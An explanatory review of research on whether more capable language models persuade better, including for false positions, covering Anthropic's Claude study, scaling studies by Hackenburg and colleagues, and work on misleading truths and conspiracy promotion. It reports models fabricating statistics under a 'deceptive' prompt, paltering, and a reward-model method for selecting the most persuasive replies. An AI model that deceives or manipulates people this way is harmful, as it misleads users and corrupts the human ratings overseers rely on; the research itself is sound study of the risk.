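# Do more capable language models argue more convincingly for false positions?

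## What deceptive persuasiveness is and how it is measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict which words come next in a text and are then trained further to act as assistants. Unless that further training has taught them to refuse, they will argue for false positions as well as true ones. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (Noels, Rogiers and colleagues, 2024) defines persuasion as a deliberate attempt to move a person's attitudes, beliefs or behaviour in a direction chosen beforehand. Researchers have run many experiments on how well models do this. Some also test whether larger, newer and more capable models are more persuasive, and whether any improvement extends to falsehoods.

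Deceptive persuasion is an attempt to convince someone of a false answer or belief, made by a persuader whom the experimenters have assigned or allowed to mislead. Truthful persuasion is an attempt to convince someone of a correct one. The persuader may be a human or a model. The judge, who is a person or, in some experiments, another model, reads the arguments and decides which answer is correct.

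These definitions leave out what the persuader believes. In ordinary usage, a liar says something he does not believe, intending others to believe it. Jones and Bergen (2024) point out in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* that scholars disagree about whether language models have beliefs or intentions. They therefore define deception by its result, a false belief in someone else. They reserve the term "strategic deception" for systems that can produce true output but produce misleading output when instructions or rewards favour it. A model that argues for whichever answer the experimenter assigns fits that description, so the experiments measure how well a model misleads on request, not whether it would do so unasked.

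Deceptive persuasiveness matters because developers use human ratings to train models, and users have to decide whether to accept a model's answers. When a model argues well for wrong answers, people's approval is no longer good evidence that its work is right. If raters reward convincing errors during training, the model can learn to produce more of them.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found that a model's past errors made it less persuasive only when participants were told the correct answers. Participants discussed four reasoning questions with a model that was always right or always wrong, and then a fifth on which it argued against an answer they held confidently and correctly. When participants had learned the correct answer after each conversation, the previously reliable model persuaded them 67% of the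 time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the reliable model persuaded them 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%. Someone reviewing work too difficult to verify is in much the same position as the participants who received no feedback. Researchers imitate this situation in two formats. In consultancy, one advocate, who may be arguing for the wrong answer, advises a judge with no opponent present. In debate, two advocates argue for opposing answers.

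### False conclusions, false claims and misleading truths

An argument's conclusion can be false even when its supporting claims are true, and vice versa. In the conversations that Jones and colleagues collected, models arguing for the correct answer to a question about the Earth shrunk to the size of a billiard ball repeatedly put Mount Everest at about 0.15 millimetres tall, when the right figure is nearer 0.04. Human persuaders arguing for correct answers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with 4.8% for OpenAI's GPT-5.

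Deception is harder to catch when every statement is true. A man selling a car can say truthfully that it has started every morning this week and leave out that the gearbox is failing. Psychologists call this paltering. *JANUS* (2026) builds on their work and tests how models present true facts when they have a goal to serve. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) distinguish the "local" truth of each claim from the "global" truth of what the claims together suggest. They told GPT-4o to promote conspiracy theories using only accurate arguments. Only about 6% of its claims were clearly false, yet it still raised belief in the theories, by roughly a third as much as it did without the restriction.

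Persuaders who are allowed to lie seldom limit themselves to misleading truths. The instructions in the experiments of Jones and colleagues allowed false information, and models defending wrong answers used it in 94% of conversations. Only 1.4% of all conversations contained misleading statements but no false ones, though this figure is uncertain because the researchers who coded the transcripts agreed poorly on what counted as misleading. Still, the two studies together suggest that persuaders use misleading truths mainly when they aren't allowed to lie.

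Counting false claims does not measure deceptive persuasion. Neither does claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) checked 466,769 claims that models made while arguing about British politics. They could measure how many claims were inaccurate but not how many people ended up with a false conclusion, because a view on public spending or immigration policy is not true or false in the way that a quiz answer is.

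### What "more capable" means

Researchers rank models in three ways, which do not always give the same order. One is by effective compute, an estimate of the computation used in pre-training, a model's initial training on text. For the open models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, the estimate is six arithmetic operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) per token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, comes to 7.2 × 10²³ operations. For closed models, researchers use outside estimates. They then take the logarithm, so each step on the scale represents ten times as much computation.

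Model generation is a simpler measure of capability, which counts later releases as more capable, but it can give a different ranking from compute. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o came out a month after GPT-4.5 but had, by that study's estimates, less than a fifth of its compute.

The remaining option is to use scores on other tasks, such as mathematics or coding. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many such scores into a capabilities index, which it uses to distinguish gains due to more compute from those due to better software. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects that no such measure is a true scale. Unlike a degree Celsius, which is the same amount of warming at any temperature, a point on a test may represent different amounts of improvement at different scores. If he is right, an experiment can show that persuasion rises with capability, but a claim that it rises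 more slowly than capability depends on which measure of capability is used.

Post-training, which is everything done after the initial training on text, complicates all of these rankings. It shapes how a model answers and what it refuses, but effective compute leaves it out. So does pre-training loss, a measure of how well the raw model predicts text. Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure does not depend on the later stage of reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A new generation usually changes both size and post-training, so comparing generations cannot show which one mattered. Test scores do reflect post-training for mathematics or coding, but the same process may also have made the model more or less persuasive. The effect can be large. Hackenburg and colleagues compared two versions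 of GPT-4o that they took to be of equal scale, and one moved people's opinions 3.5 points further than the other, in a study where the average conversation moved them about 9 points. The cleanest remedy is to give models of different sizes identical post-training, as that team did with its open models, although nobody outside the laboratory uses the resulting models.

Refusals also make persuasiveness harder to measure. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) tests only whether a model tries to persuade, not whether it succeeds. The attempt rate is the share of conversations in which a model argues for its assigned position instead of refusing or arguing against it. A model that shifts belief by 20 points whenever it argues, but argues in only half its conversations and moves nobody in the rest, has an average effect of 10 points. It will look like a weaker persuader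 than a model that shifts belief by 12 points every time. Attempt rates differ widely in practice. Costello and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 argued for the assigned conspiracy theory in 21% of conversations and Claude Opus 4.6 in 97%. A low average from a highly capable model may therefore reflect a low attempt rate more than a lack of skill.

### Measuring the effect

The persuasive effect is the change in belief, attitude or answer that the persuader causes. Studies of political opinion measure attitude shift. People rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after talking to the model, and the researchers compare them with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Studies of factual claims measure belief shift in the same way, but people rate how likely the claim is to be true. Quiz experiments can measure the compliance rate, which is the share of questions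 on which a quiz taker gives the answer the persuader argued for. They can also compare the accuracy of quiz takers who had a persuader with that of quiz takers who worked alone. Readers' ratings of how convincing a text seems are only a proxy for the persuasive effect, because readers can find a text convincing without changing their minds.

Compliance is the easiest of these measures to misread because it includes people who would have chosen the wrong answer anyway. Suppose 100 people answer a question with two options on their own, and 30 get it wrong. Another 100 similar people hear a persuader argue for the wrong answer, and 45 get it wrong. The compliance rate is 45%, but 30 of those 45 people would have been wrong without the persuader, so the persuasive effect is 15 points. These figures are invented, but Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) found almost exactly these error rates when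 Claude 3.5 Sonnet argued for wrong answers in a quiz, in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*.

Suppose the same persuader now argues for the right answer to a third group, and only 10 people err. Compliance is 90% and the effect is 20 points. The truth advantage is the amount by which truthful persuasion outperforms deceptive persuasion by the same persuader. Here it is 45 points when measured by compliance and 5 points when measured by effect. These figures differ by 40 points because 70 people in every hundred knew the answer to begin with and 30 did not, so the difference has nothing to do with the persuader.

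Where there is no group working alone, a chance baseline can do a similar job. Jones and colleagues had their model argue against the participant's first answer and asked how often people would have switched by guesswork. They put this at (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence in the first answer, from 0 to 1. Someone who is certain never switches by chance, and someone with no idea switches half the time. In one of their experiments, on questions people felt unsure about, the model succeeded 79% of the time against a baseline of 40%. In another, on questions people felt sure about, it succeeded 42% of the time against a baseline of about 3%. The raw rates differ almost twofold, yet the excess over chance is 39 points in both. (The experiments differed in other respects too, so the match may be partly luck.)

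Only questions with known answers show deception directly. A shift in someone's view of a tax proposal demonstrates persuasion, but no fact can show that the new view is mistaken. Conspiracy theories come closer to having known answers. In the study by Costello and colleagues, an automated fact-check rated 91% of the participants' chosen theories false and 2% true. Quiz questions have agreed answers, so each person moved to the wrong answer counts as one person deceived. The drawback is that people could look up those answers, while human judgment is most needed on questions where they cannot.

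### Three meanings of growth

The claim that models are getting better at deceptive persuasion can mean three things: the deceptive effect is larger, so a newer model leads more people to wrong answers; the truth advantage is shrinking, so being right helps the persuader less; or the model's lead over human persuaders is widening. The invented figures below, in points of persuasive effect, start from the example above and change one of these at a time.

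| Case | Model, deceptive | Model, truthful | Humans, deceptive | Truth advantage | Lead over humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 15 | 20 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Larger deceptive effect only | 20 | 25 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Smaller truth advantage only | 15 | 17 | 10 | 2 | 5 |
| Wider lead only | 15 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The deceptive effect can grow while the truth advantage and the model's lead over humans stay the same, if the model has become better at arguing in general and the experimenters have recruited stronger human opponents. The truth advantage can shrink without the model deceiving more people, if the model has become less helpful when it is right. Its lead over humans can widen because the humans in the second study argued less well.

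The truth advantage matters most for a judge who cannot tell which side the persuader is on. If the persuader is equally likely to argue for the right answer or the wrong one, listening raises the judge's accuracy by half the truth advantage. That is 2.5 points for the older model, 1 point where the advantage has shrunk to 2, and nothing where it is zero. The deceptive effect matters more when someone has instructed the model to mislead every time, and the lead over humans matters to anyone deciding whether to replace human propagandists with software.

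In the last experiment of Jones and colleagues, GPT-5 won agreement 78% of the time when arguing for the truth and 63% when arguing for a falsehood, while human persuaders managed 65% and 33%. The model's truth advantage was 15 points, about half the human advantage of 32, but the sample was too small to rule out chance as the reason for the difference. The advantage also depended heavily on how confident participants were in their first answer. Across all four experiments, it was about 1 point at 50% confidence and about 17 points at 90%. A study that used only questions people felt unsure about would find almost no truth advantage in any model.

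Models' lead over humans depends just as much on the experimental set-up. Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and concluded that models can match human persuaders. Differences in the studies' conditions accounted for about 82% of the variation in their results, so two leads measured in different experiments are weak evidence of a trend.

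## Written arguments from three generations of Claude and from 24 models of different sizes

Research on whether more capable models persuade better largely began with two studies in the spring of 2024. Anthropic compared five of its Claude models from three generations and found that the newer ones were more persuasive. Researchers led by Kobi Hackenburg at the University of Oxford compared 24 models of very different sizes and found that increases in size improved persuasiveness less and less. In both studies, people read a single written message and could not reply to it. Developers have long since released more capable models than any tested in these studies.

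Almost all of the positions in both studies were opinions, so the results are evidence about persuasion in general and only indirect evidence about deception.

### Five Claude models and 56 opinions

Anthropic's *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models* (2024), by Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues, covered 28 topics on which the researchers expected few people to have fixed views, such as online content moderation and ethical rules for space exploration. They wrote one claim in favour and one against for each topic, 56 in all. Three people per claim each wrote an argument of about 250 words for it, and the most persuasive author earned a bonus.

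The models wrote arguments of the same length under four prompts. One asked for a compelling case that would convince a sceptic. Another told the model to act as an expert persuasive writer and mix emotional appeal, logic and credibility. The "Logical Reasoning" prompt asked it to justify the position by argument, and the "Deceptive" prompt allowed it to make up facts, statistics and sources.

Readers rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read one argument for it, and rated the claim again. The persuasiveness score is the average rise in their ratings. Three people rated each argument, so each model's score is based on 56 × 4 × 3 = 672 ratings. *Large Language Models are as persuasive as humans, but how?* (Carrasco-Farré, 2024) reanalysed the data and counted 522 ratings of human arguments.

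The score rose with each generation of the larger "frontier" models, from Claude 1.3 to Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus, and of the smaller, cheaper "compact" models, from Claude Instant 1.2 to Claude 3 Haiku. Human arguments scored highest, but their lead over Claude 3 Opus was small enough to be due to chance. Jones and Bergen put the shift for the best model at about half a point on a seven-point scale, equivalent to roughly 8 points out of 100. Most readers either kept their original rating or raised it by one point.

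The trend is consistent, but it is based on only three models in one class and two in the other. Anthropic said that models become more persuasive as they get larger and more capable. It did not disclose the models' sizes, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of size. It also did not report how often each model attempted the task, and occasional refusals by the older models could account for part of the rise.

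The comparison with humans could also overstate or understate how persuasive the models are. Anthropic acknowledged that the human writers were not experts in persuasion, and experts might have scored higher. But each model's score is an average over four prompts, including the weaker ones, whereas someone running a propaganda campaign would use only the best. A model whose average equals the human score could therefore beat that score with its best prompt.

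### The prompt that allowed invented facts

The deceptive prompt was the most persuasive of the four overall. Logical reasoning and evidence worked better than rhetoric and emotion, even when the evidence was inaccurate. Anthropic suggested that people may accept what they read without checking it.

This finding does not establish that the models led readers to false conclusions. The models argued both for and against every claim, including the claim that emotional AI companions should be regulated. A reader who became more supportive of regulation because of an invented statistic formed that opinion on bad grounds, but that does not make the opinion false. The reader may well have believed the statistic too, which would be deception in the full sense, but Anthropic asked only about support for the claim.

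The prompt also encouraged the model to use facts, figures and sources while allowing it to invent them, and either instruction could have produced the advantage. A prompt that asked for just as much evidence but required accuracy would have separated the two effects, but Anthropic did not include one.

Anthropic charted the prompts separately for each model, but concluded only that prompts worked differently on different models and that the deceptive prompt did best overall. These conclusions do not establish whether the deceptive prompt's lead grew or shrank from one generation to the next.

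The data are also thin for this purpose, with only 168 ratings for each combination of model and prompt. Assuming individual shifts have a standard deviation of one point (a guess, but a reasonable one because most readers move by zero or one), the margin of error on the deceptive prompt's lead over one other prompt would be about 0.2 points for a single model. It would be about 0.3 points for the change in that lead between two models. The entire effect of Claude 3 Opus was about 0.5 points, so only a large change in the lead would be detectable. Carrasco-Farré broke the arguments down by prompt, but only for Claude 3 Opus, and compared their language rather than their effect on readers.

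Timm, Talele and Haimes (2025), in *Tailored Truths*, used Anthropic's topics and, like Anthropic, let the model make things up. Their 33 participants read static arguments by humans and by GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and also argued with the model directly under four sets of instructions. The human and GPT-4o-mini static arguments were about equally persuasive. The most persuasive approach was a live exchange in which the model fabricated statistics and tailored its arguments to the participant's personality and background. It had a 51% chance of shifting someone in the intended direction, against 32% for a static human argument.

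Among 33 people, that gap is about six. Unlike the human argument, the winning approach was interactive, personal and partly made up, so it is unclear how much the falsehoods contributed. Timm and colleagues used only one model, so their result cannot show a trend.

### Arguing that water does not freeze at 0 °C

Anthropic's study included one small test of deceptive persuasion, though the researchers intended it as a control. They had Claude 2 argue against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, to measure how much ratings change through inattention or noise. The score was close to zero.

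The control consisted of 57 ratings of arguments by one model, about facts that readers were already sure of, so it does not show that people resist false claims in general. It is unknown whether Claude 3 Opus would have done better than Claude 1.3 at the same task. People are much easier to mislead when they are less certain, as in Liu and colleagues' quiz, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the share of wrong answers by about half.

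The near-zero score on the physics control also does not rule out politeness on the policy questions. Anthropic noted that some participants may have reported a larger shift because they thought the researchers expected it. A polite participant could easily go from 4 to 5 on space tourism, but would feel absurd agreeing that water does not freeze at 0 °C. Politeness could therefore inflate every model's score. It is less likely to affect the models' ranking, because readers of Claude 2 had as much reason to be polite as readers of Claude 3 Opus.

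### From 70 million parameters to the frontier

In *Evidence of a Log Scaling Law for Political Persuasion*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of model size. They took 22 open models from five families, ranging from 70 million to 72 billion parameters, and trained each to follow instructions on the same 10,000 examples. They also included GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, two commercial models whose developers had not disclosed their size. The researchers assumed each had 300 billion parameters and checked that larger guesses gave similar results.

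Each model wrote three messages of about 200 words for each of ten positions on US policy, 720 in total. The positions included abolishing the electoral college, tightening the border and requiring people to work to receive Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

The researchers then randomly divided 25,982 American adults into three groups. Three quarters read a message by a model, 5% read one by a human, and 20% read nothing and served as the control group. Everyone rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100. Nobody gave a rating beforehand, so readers had no earlier answer to stick to or to change to please the researchers.

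The fitted relation between size and effect, in points, was

effect ≈ 5.77 + 1.26 × ln(N / N₀)

where N is the number of parameters, N₀ is the average size in the sample on a logarithmic scale, and ln is the natural logarithm. A model of average size moved people by 5.77 points. Doubling the size adds 1.26 × 0.69, or about 0.9 points, and multiplying it by ten adds 2.9. The 95% confidence interval for a tenfold increase runs from about 1.5 to 4.3 points, so the sample leaves little doubt that larger models did better.

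Returns diminish because the gain is proportional to the logarithm of model size. Going from 7 billion to 70 billion parameters adds 2.9 points, and so does going from 70 billion to 700 billion. The second step takes 630 billion more parameters and the first only 63 billion, so each extra billion contributes a tenth as much on average.

The real curve may be even flatter at the top than the fitted logarithmic one. On the fitted curve, a model with 300 billion parameters should beat one with 7 billion by 4.7 points. Yet neither GPT-4-Turbo nor Claude 3 Opus was significantly more persuasive than Qwen1.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model from Alibaba. The journal version, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (2025), compared the logarithmic curve with several others and found that a log-logistic curve, which climbs and then levels off,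 fit best.

Any forecast depends heavily on the choice of curve. The table gives the expected gain over a model with 300 billion parameters. The log-logistic figures are the researchers' own, and the logarithmic ones follow from the formula above.

| Model size | Gain on the logarithmic line | Gain on the log-logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 3 trillion parameters | 2.9 points | under 1 point |
| 30 trillion parameters | 5.8 points | 1.25 points |

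The evidence for the flatter curve is fairly weak. The researchers had not planned the comparison in advance. When they left out each model in turn and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 points for the log-logistic curve and 1.47 for the logarithmic one. A power law, under which future models could gain as much as 5 points, did only slightly worse, at 1.51. The data show that returns diminished up to the frontier of early 2024, but they are much weaker evidence about whether persuasion has a ceiling. Hackenburg and colleagues restricted their forecast to single messages from models not trained specifically to persuade.

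None of the 24 models was significantly more persuasive than the human messages, which earlier research had found effective. According to Jones and Bergen, the human messages moved people by about 8.5 points and the largest models by up to about 10. After accounting for model size and issue, the standard deviation between individual messages was 3.4 points, compared with about 1 point between models. The effect on a reader therefore depended more on which message they read than on which of two similarly sized models wrote it.

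### Coherence and staying on topic

To explain why the larger models did better, Hackenburg and colleagues measured several features of the messages, including length, richness of vocabulary, and use of moral and emotional language. Only one feature, which they called task completion, reliably predicted how persuasive a model was. A message earned one point for mostly correct spelling and grammar, one for keeping to the assigned issue, and one for arguing on the assigned side. Two of the researchers scored 200 messages by hand, and GPT-4, whose judgements matched theirs 96% of the time, then scored the full set.

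The researchers estimated that models averaging 2 or less out of 3 for task completion persuaded nobody. Persuasiveness rose steeply between 2.5 and 3. Larger models scored higher on task completion, and the two commercial models had perfect scores. After the researchers adjusted for task completion, the link between size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

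Suppose that a message that completes the task moves readers by 10 points, and a garbled or off-topic one has no effect. A small model that completes the task six times in ten has an average effect of 6 points. A larger model that always completes it averages 10, and so does a model a hundred times larger. Average persuasion rises with size and then levels off, even though all the completed messages are equally persuasive. A low attempt rate lowers the average in the same way, but there the model is refusing the task rather than failing at it.

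In the first version of their paper, Hackenburg and colleagues wrote that model size appeared to increase persuasiveness only to the extent that it improved task completion. The journal version is more cautious, which is justified because task completion was not randomly assigned. If larger models also chose better arguments, that skill would rise along with the task completion score, and adjusting for the score would remove part of the skill's effect too.

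The test is also very easy. A dull message and a brilliant one can both score the maximum of 3, so a model that reaches it may still have plenty of room to become more persuasive. The score best explains differences at the bottom of the size range, where 14 of the 24 models had 7 billion parameters or fewer. Before any adjustment for task completion, the link between size and persuasion still held when the researchers excluded the smallest model, whose messages participants were much more likely to recognise as AI-written.

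If task completion is the explanation, larger models should have improved in much the same way at arguing for falsehoods, because a misleading message also has to be coherent, relevant and argue for the assigned side. That would be a general gain in persuasiveness rather than a special talent for deception. But this inference extends a result about opinions to matters of fact, where a reader who knows the subject can reject a well-written falsehood. Hackenburg and colleagues neither asked models to defend false claims nor scored the accuracy of what they wrote.

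### Why newer models gained while larger ones levelled off

Claude 3 Opus, the one model at the top of the range that both studies tested, was about as persuasive as human writers in each. Half a point on Anthropic's scale is also close to the 10 or so points that Hackenburg's team found for the largest models. The two studies' results seem to differ on the trend, and much of that difference comes from what each set of researchers compared.

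The largest of the 24 models was more than 4,000 times the size of the smallest, and some could barely write an argument. Anthropic's five models were all commercial assistants. If all five could reliably write a coherent page arguing the assigned side of an issue, task completion cannot explain why the newer ones scored higher. Either something else improved, or the older models followed their instructions less faithfully than one would expect of a commercial product.

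Sample size explains less of the difference between the two studies than their totals suggest. The larger study assigned about 2,400 people to each of its four largest models but only about 350 to each of the 14 smallest, compared with Anthropic's 672 ratings per model. Anthropic also measured each person twice, which removes much of the noise from people's differing initial opinions. The larger study had a proper control group and 24 models to fit a trend to, many of them differing in little besides size.

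Topics probably matter more. Axios, in *Anthropic says its AI models are as persuasive as humans* (2024), pointed out that Anthropic chose less polarised issues, so the effect on contentious debates was unknown. Hackenburg's team used issues that Americans argue about and found that the benefit of model size varied widely between them. Messages about affirmative action had little effect and larger models added little, but on privatising veterans' healthcare the effect was much bigger and the gains from size tailed off more slowly. People had few settled views on Anthropic's topics, so these may have resembled veterans' healthcare, which would make differences between models easier to see.

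The two results may also be compatible, because persuasiveness can rise steadily from one generation to the next even if each added parameter contributes less than the last. Suppose, for illustration, that Claude 3 Opus had ten times as many parameters as Claude 1.3. The logarithmic line predicts a gain of 2.9 points out of 100, or about 0.17 on Anthropic's seven-point scale. Since the total effect was about 0.5, that gain would look like a clear rise on a bar chart.

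The remaining possible explanation is post-training, which Hackenburg's team held constant for the open models but Anthropic could change with every release. The evidence on its importance is mixed. In a pilot with 2,325 people, Hackenburg's team compared four versions of Llama-2-7B, three that it had post-trained on different public datasets and one that Meta had post-trained with its own extensive procedures, and found no significant difference in persuasiveness. For live conversation, however, the *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes two versions of one model that differed in persuasiveness by more than the predicted gain from 100 times more pre-training compute. Better post-training is therefore a plausible reason for the rise from Claude 1.3 to Claude 3 Opus in the single messages that Anthropic tested, but so is larger size, and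 nobody outside the company can separate the two effects without knowing the models' sizes.

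## Model size, training and factual accuracy in political conversations

The studies of single messages left open whether size or post-training made newer models more persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, released as a preprint in July 2025 and published in *Science* that December, is the largest attempt to separate the two. Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models argue with people in live conversation, then checked the models' factual claims. Post-training affected persuasion more than size did. The training and prompting that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate, whereas increasing model size improved both persuasion and accuracy.

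### Conversations about 707 policy positions

The researchers ran three experiments in the UK between December 2024 and May 2025. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, many of whom took part more than once.

Each participant received one of 707 positions at random. One was that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more, and another was that the country should strip British citizenship from minors who leave to join terrorist organisations. Participants answered three questions about the assigned position on scales from 0 to 100, talked to a model for between 2 and 10 turns, and answered the questions again. The model had instructions to win support for the position without revealing that aim. Most of the control group chatted with a model about harmless subjects such as cats or office work.

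Participants could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for an average of seven turns and nine minutes. The researchers acknowledge that people may be less willing to argue about politics with a chatbot outside a paid survey.

Conversation changed people's opinions more than reading did. A 200-word message from GPT-4o shifted opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it added another 2.9. For GPT-4.5, a written message shifted opinion by 6.9 points, and conversation added 3.6. This advantage may not last. Among participants contacted again a month after the first experiment, those who had talked to GPT-4o were still 3.2 points above the control group, and those who had only read its message were 3.0 points above.

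### What ten times more compute adds

For their scaling analysis, the researchers used 17 models that they had not trained to persuade. The largest, Grok-3 from Elon Musk's company xAI, had by outside estimates more than 60,000 times the pre-training compute of the smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B. They fitted a straight line of the form

effect = a + b × log₁₀(C)

where C is effective compute and b is the number of points gained each time compute rises tenfold.

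Across all 17 models, b was 1.59 points (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The best-controlled estimate comes from ten open models that the researchers post-trained in the same way, on 100,000 ordinary conversations unrelated to persuasion. For these, b was 1.83 points (1.42 to 2.25). Among models post-trained by their developers, it was only 0.32 points (−1.18 to 1.85).

Size may still matter at the frontier, despite the low figure for developers' models. The interval around that figure is wide enough to include a gain as large as the one among the open models. There were few developers' models, their post-training differed in ways outsiders can't see, and their compute is partly guesswork. (The estimate for GPT-4o in the paper's supplement is four times the one in its main text.) Still, these models showed little sign of a benefit from size. In the second experiment, GPT-3.5 and the August 2024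 version of GPT-4o both moved opinion by about 8.5 points, although GPT-4o had an estimated 15 times the compute.

A straight line on a logarithmic scale already implies diminishing returns to compute, but among the open models returns may have diminished even faster. Going from Qwen1.5-0.5B to Qwen1.5-7B multiplied compute by 23 and raised the effect from 1.2 to 5.4 points. Going from Qwen1.5-7B to Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model, multiplied compute by 217 but added only another 3.3 points. A flexible curve predicted these models' results somewhat better than the straight line did, but the improvement was not statistically significant, so the researchers kept the line. Their forecasts for still larger models could therefore be too high.

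### Two versions of GPT-4o

The study's best-known comparison is between two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, which the researchers assumed differed only in post-training. The newer version led by an average of 3.50 points across all conditions in the third experiment.

On the fitted line, a tenfold increase in compute adds 1.59 points and a hundredfold increase adds about 3.19. To gain 3.50 points from scale alone, a developer would need about 160 times as much compute (10^(3.50/1.59)). OpenAI achieved that gain in seven months by changing how it trained the model to behave, and it may not have been aiming for persuasiveness.

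OpenAI's post-training was worth more than a tenfold increase in scale and roughly as much as a hundredfold increase, though it is uncertain whether it was worth slightly more or slightly less than the latter. Half of the conversations behind the 3.50-point gap used an extra persuasion technique, described below. Between the unmodified versions, the gap was 3.15 points, equivalent to the gain from about 96 times the compute. With the steeper slope from the open models, a hundredfold increase would add 3.66 points, more than either gap. The 95% interval for the overall slope puts the gain from a hundredfold increase between 2.1 and 4.3 points.

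The comparison also depends on the two versions being the same size, which OpenAI has not confirmed. The first experiment included two versions of Alibaba's Qwen1.5-72B, a model of known size. The version with the researchers' simple post-training moved opinion by 6.3 points, and the version with Alibaba's own post-training moved it by 8.7. That gap of 2.4 points is equivalent to about 33 times the compute on the overall line. Both companies' post-training thus made a large difference to persuasiveness, and in Alibaba's case model size cannot explain the difference.

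### Choosing the most persuasive of 12 replies

Developers' post-training serves many purposes at once. Hackenburg and colleagues also tested training aimed only at persuasion, using two methods.

The simpler method was imitation. The researchers picked out about 9,000 conversations in which people had changed their minds more than expected from their initial opinions, personal characteristics and assigned issue. They then trained open models to write in the same way. This added only 0.26 points, which could easily be due to chance.

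The more successful method used a reward model, a second model that scores what the first one writes. The researchers built it using 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, for which they knew how far each participant's opinion had moved. They trained a copy of GPT-4o to read the first turn of a conversation, then the first two turns, and so on, and predict each time how persuasive the whole conversation would be. They also trained it to predict the participant's next message and ratings of the conversation, which made it less likely to memorise quirks of the training data.

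During a live conversation, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies to each of the participant's messages, or 20 in the third experiment. The reward model scored each candidate based on the conversation so far, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score. This process did not change the persuading model, so the whole improvement came from discarding its weaker replies.

For the two open models in the second experiment, this selection added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3. The smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, gained most. Its effect rose 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, which put it about level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, a model with about 50 times as much compute and an effect of 8.6 points.

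In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg concluded that very small, widely available models can be fine-tuned to be as persuasive as huge proprietary ones. The paper adds that people with limited computing resources could build such a model and bypass the safeguards on commercial models. That claim goes somewhat beyond what the experiment showed. Fine-tuning the small model achieved little. The gain came from a reward model, a version of GPT-4o, so every reply in these conversations depended on a large proprietary model reading 12 drafts. A small reward model might work nearly as well, but the researchers did not test one.

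Selection helped developers' own models much less, by 0.63 points on average. The researchers suggest that these models write more consistent replies, so the reward model has less to choose between. Less variation would reduce the gain. If the persuasiveness of replies follows a bell curve and the scoring is perfect, the best of 12 is on average 1.6 standard deviations better than a typical one, so a model whose replies vary half as much would gain half as much. Choosing from 20 replies would help only a little more, since the best of 20 is on average 1.9 standard deviations better.

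### The information prompt

The instructions given to the models also mattered. The researchers randomly gave each model one of eight prompts. In the basic prompt, they told it only to be as persuasive as it could. In others, they asked for storytelling, appeals to the participant's moral values, or "deep canvassing", in which the model draws out a person's views before arguing. In the information prompt, they told the model to lead with its strongest evidence, concentrate on facts the participant was unlikely to know, and cite particular studies and experts.

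The information prompt worked best, moving people by 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the basic prompt. Storytelling made no difference, while moral appeals and deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt. In a separate test, tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point.

The prompts that produced the most fact-checkable claims also tended to be the most persuasive. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with a gain in persuasion of about 0.3 points. The claims themselves may not have caused the gain, because a prompt that asks for evidence also changes a model's tone and the structure of its argument. Participants' reports of how much they had learned showed the same pattern, so it does not depend on how the researchers counted claims.

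The table gives results from the third experiment, averaged over conversations with and without the reward model. "Accurate" is the average share of a conversation's claims that passed the fact-check described below.

| Model | Prompt | Claims per conversation | Accurate | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | Other seven | 2.9 | 90% | 8.5 points |
| | Information | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 points |
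| GPT-4.5 | Other seven | 8.3 | 82% | 10.5 points |
| | Information | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 points |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | Other seven | 9.4 | 78% | 11.8 points |
| | Information | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 points |
| Grok-3 | Other seven | 13.0 | 73% | 9.0 points |
| | Information | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 points |

With the information prompt, every model made more claims, was more persuasive and was less accurate. Claim density may not fully explain persuasiveness, since Grok-3 made more claims than any other model under either kind of prompt but was less persuasive than GPT-4.5 or the newer GPT-4o. More than half of Grok-3's claims under the information prompt were inaccurate.

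### Fact-checking 466,769 claims

The researchers automated the fact-checking because there were too many claims for people to check. GPT-4o extracted the fact-checkable claims from each message, leaving out common knowledge. A version of GPT-4o with web search then looked for sources and scored each claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). The researchers counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50.

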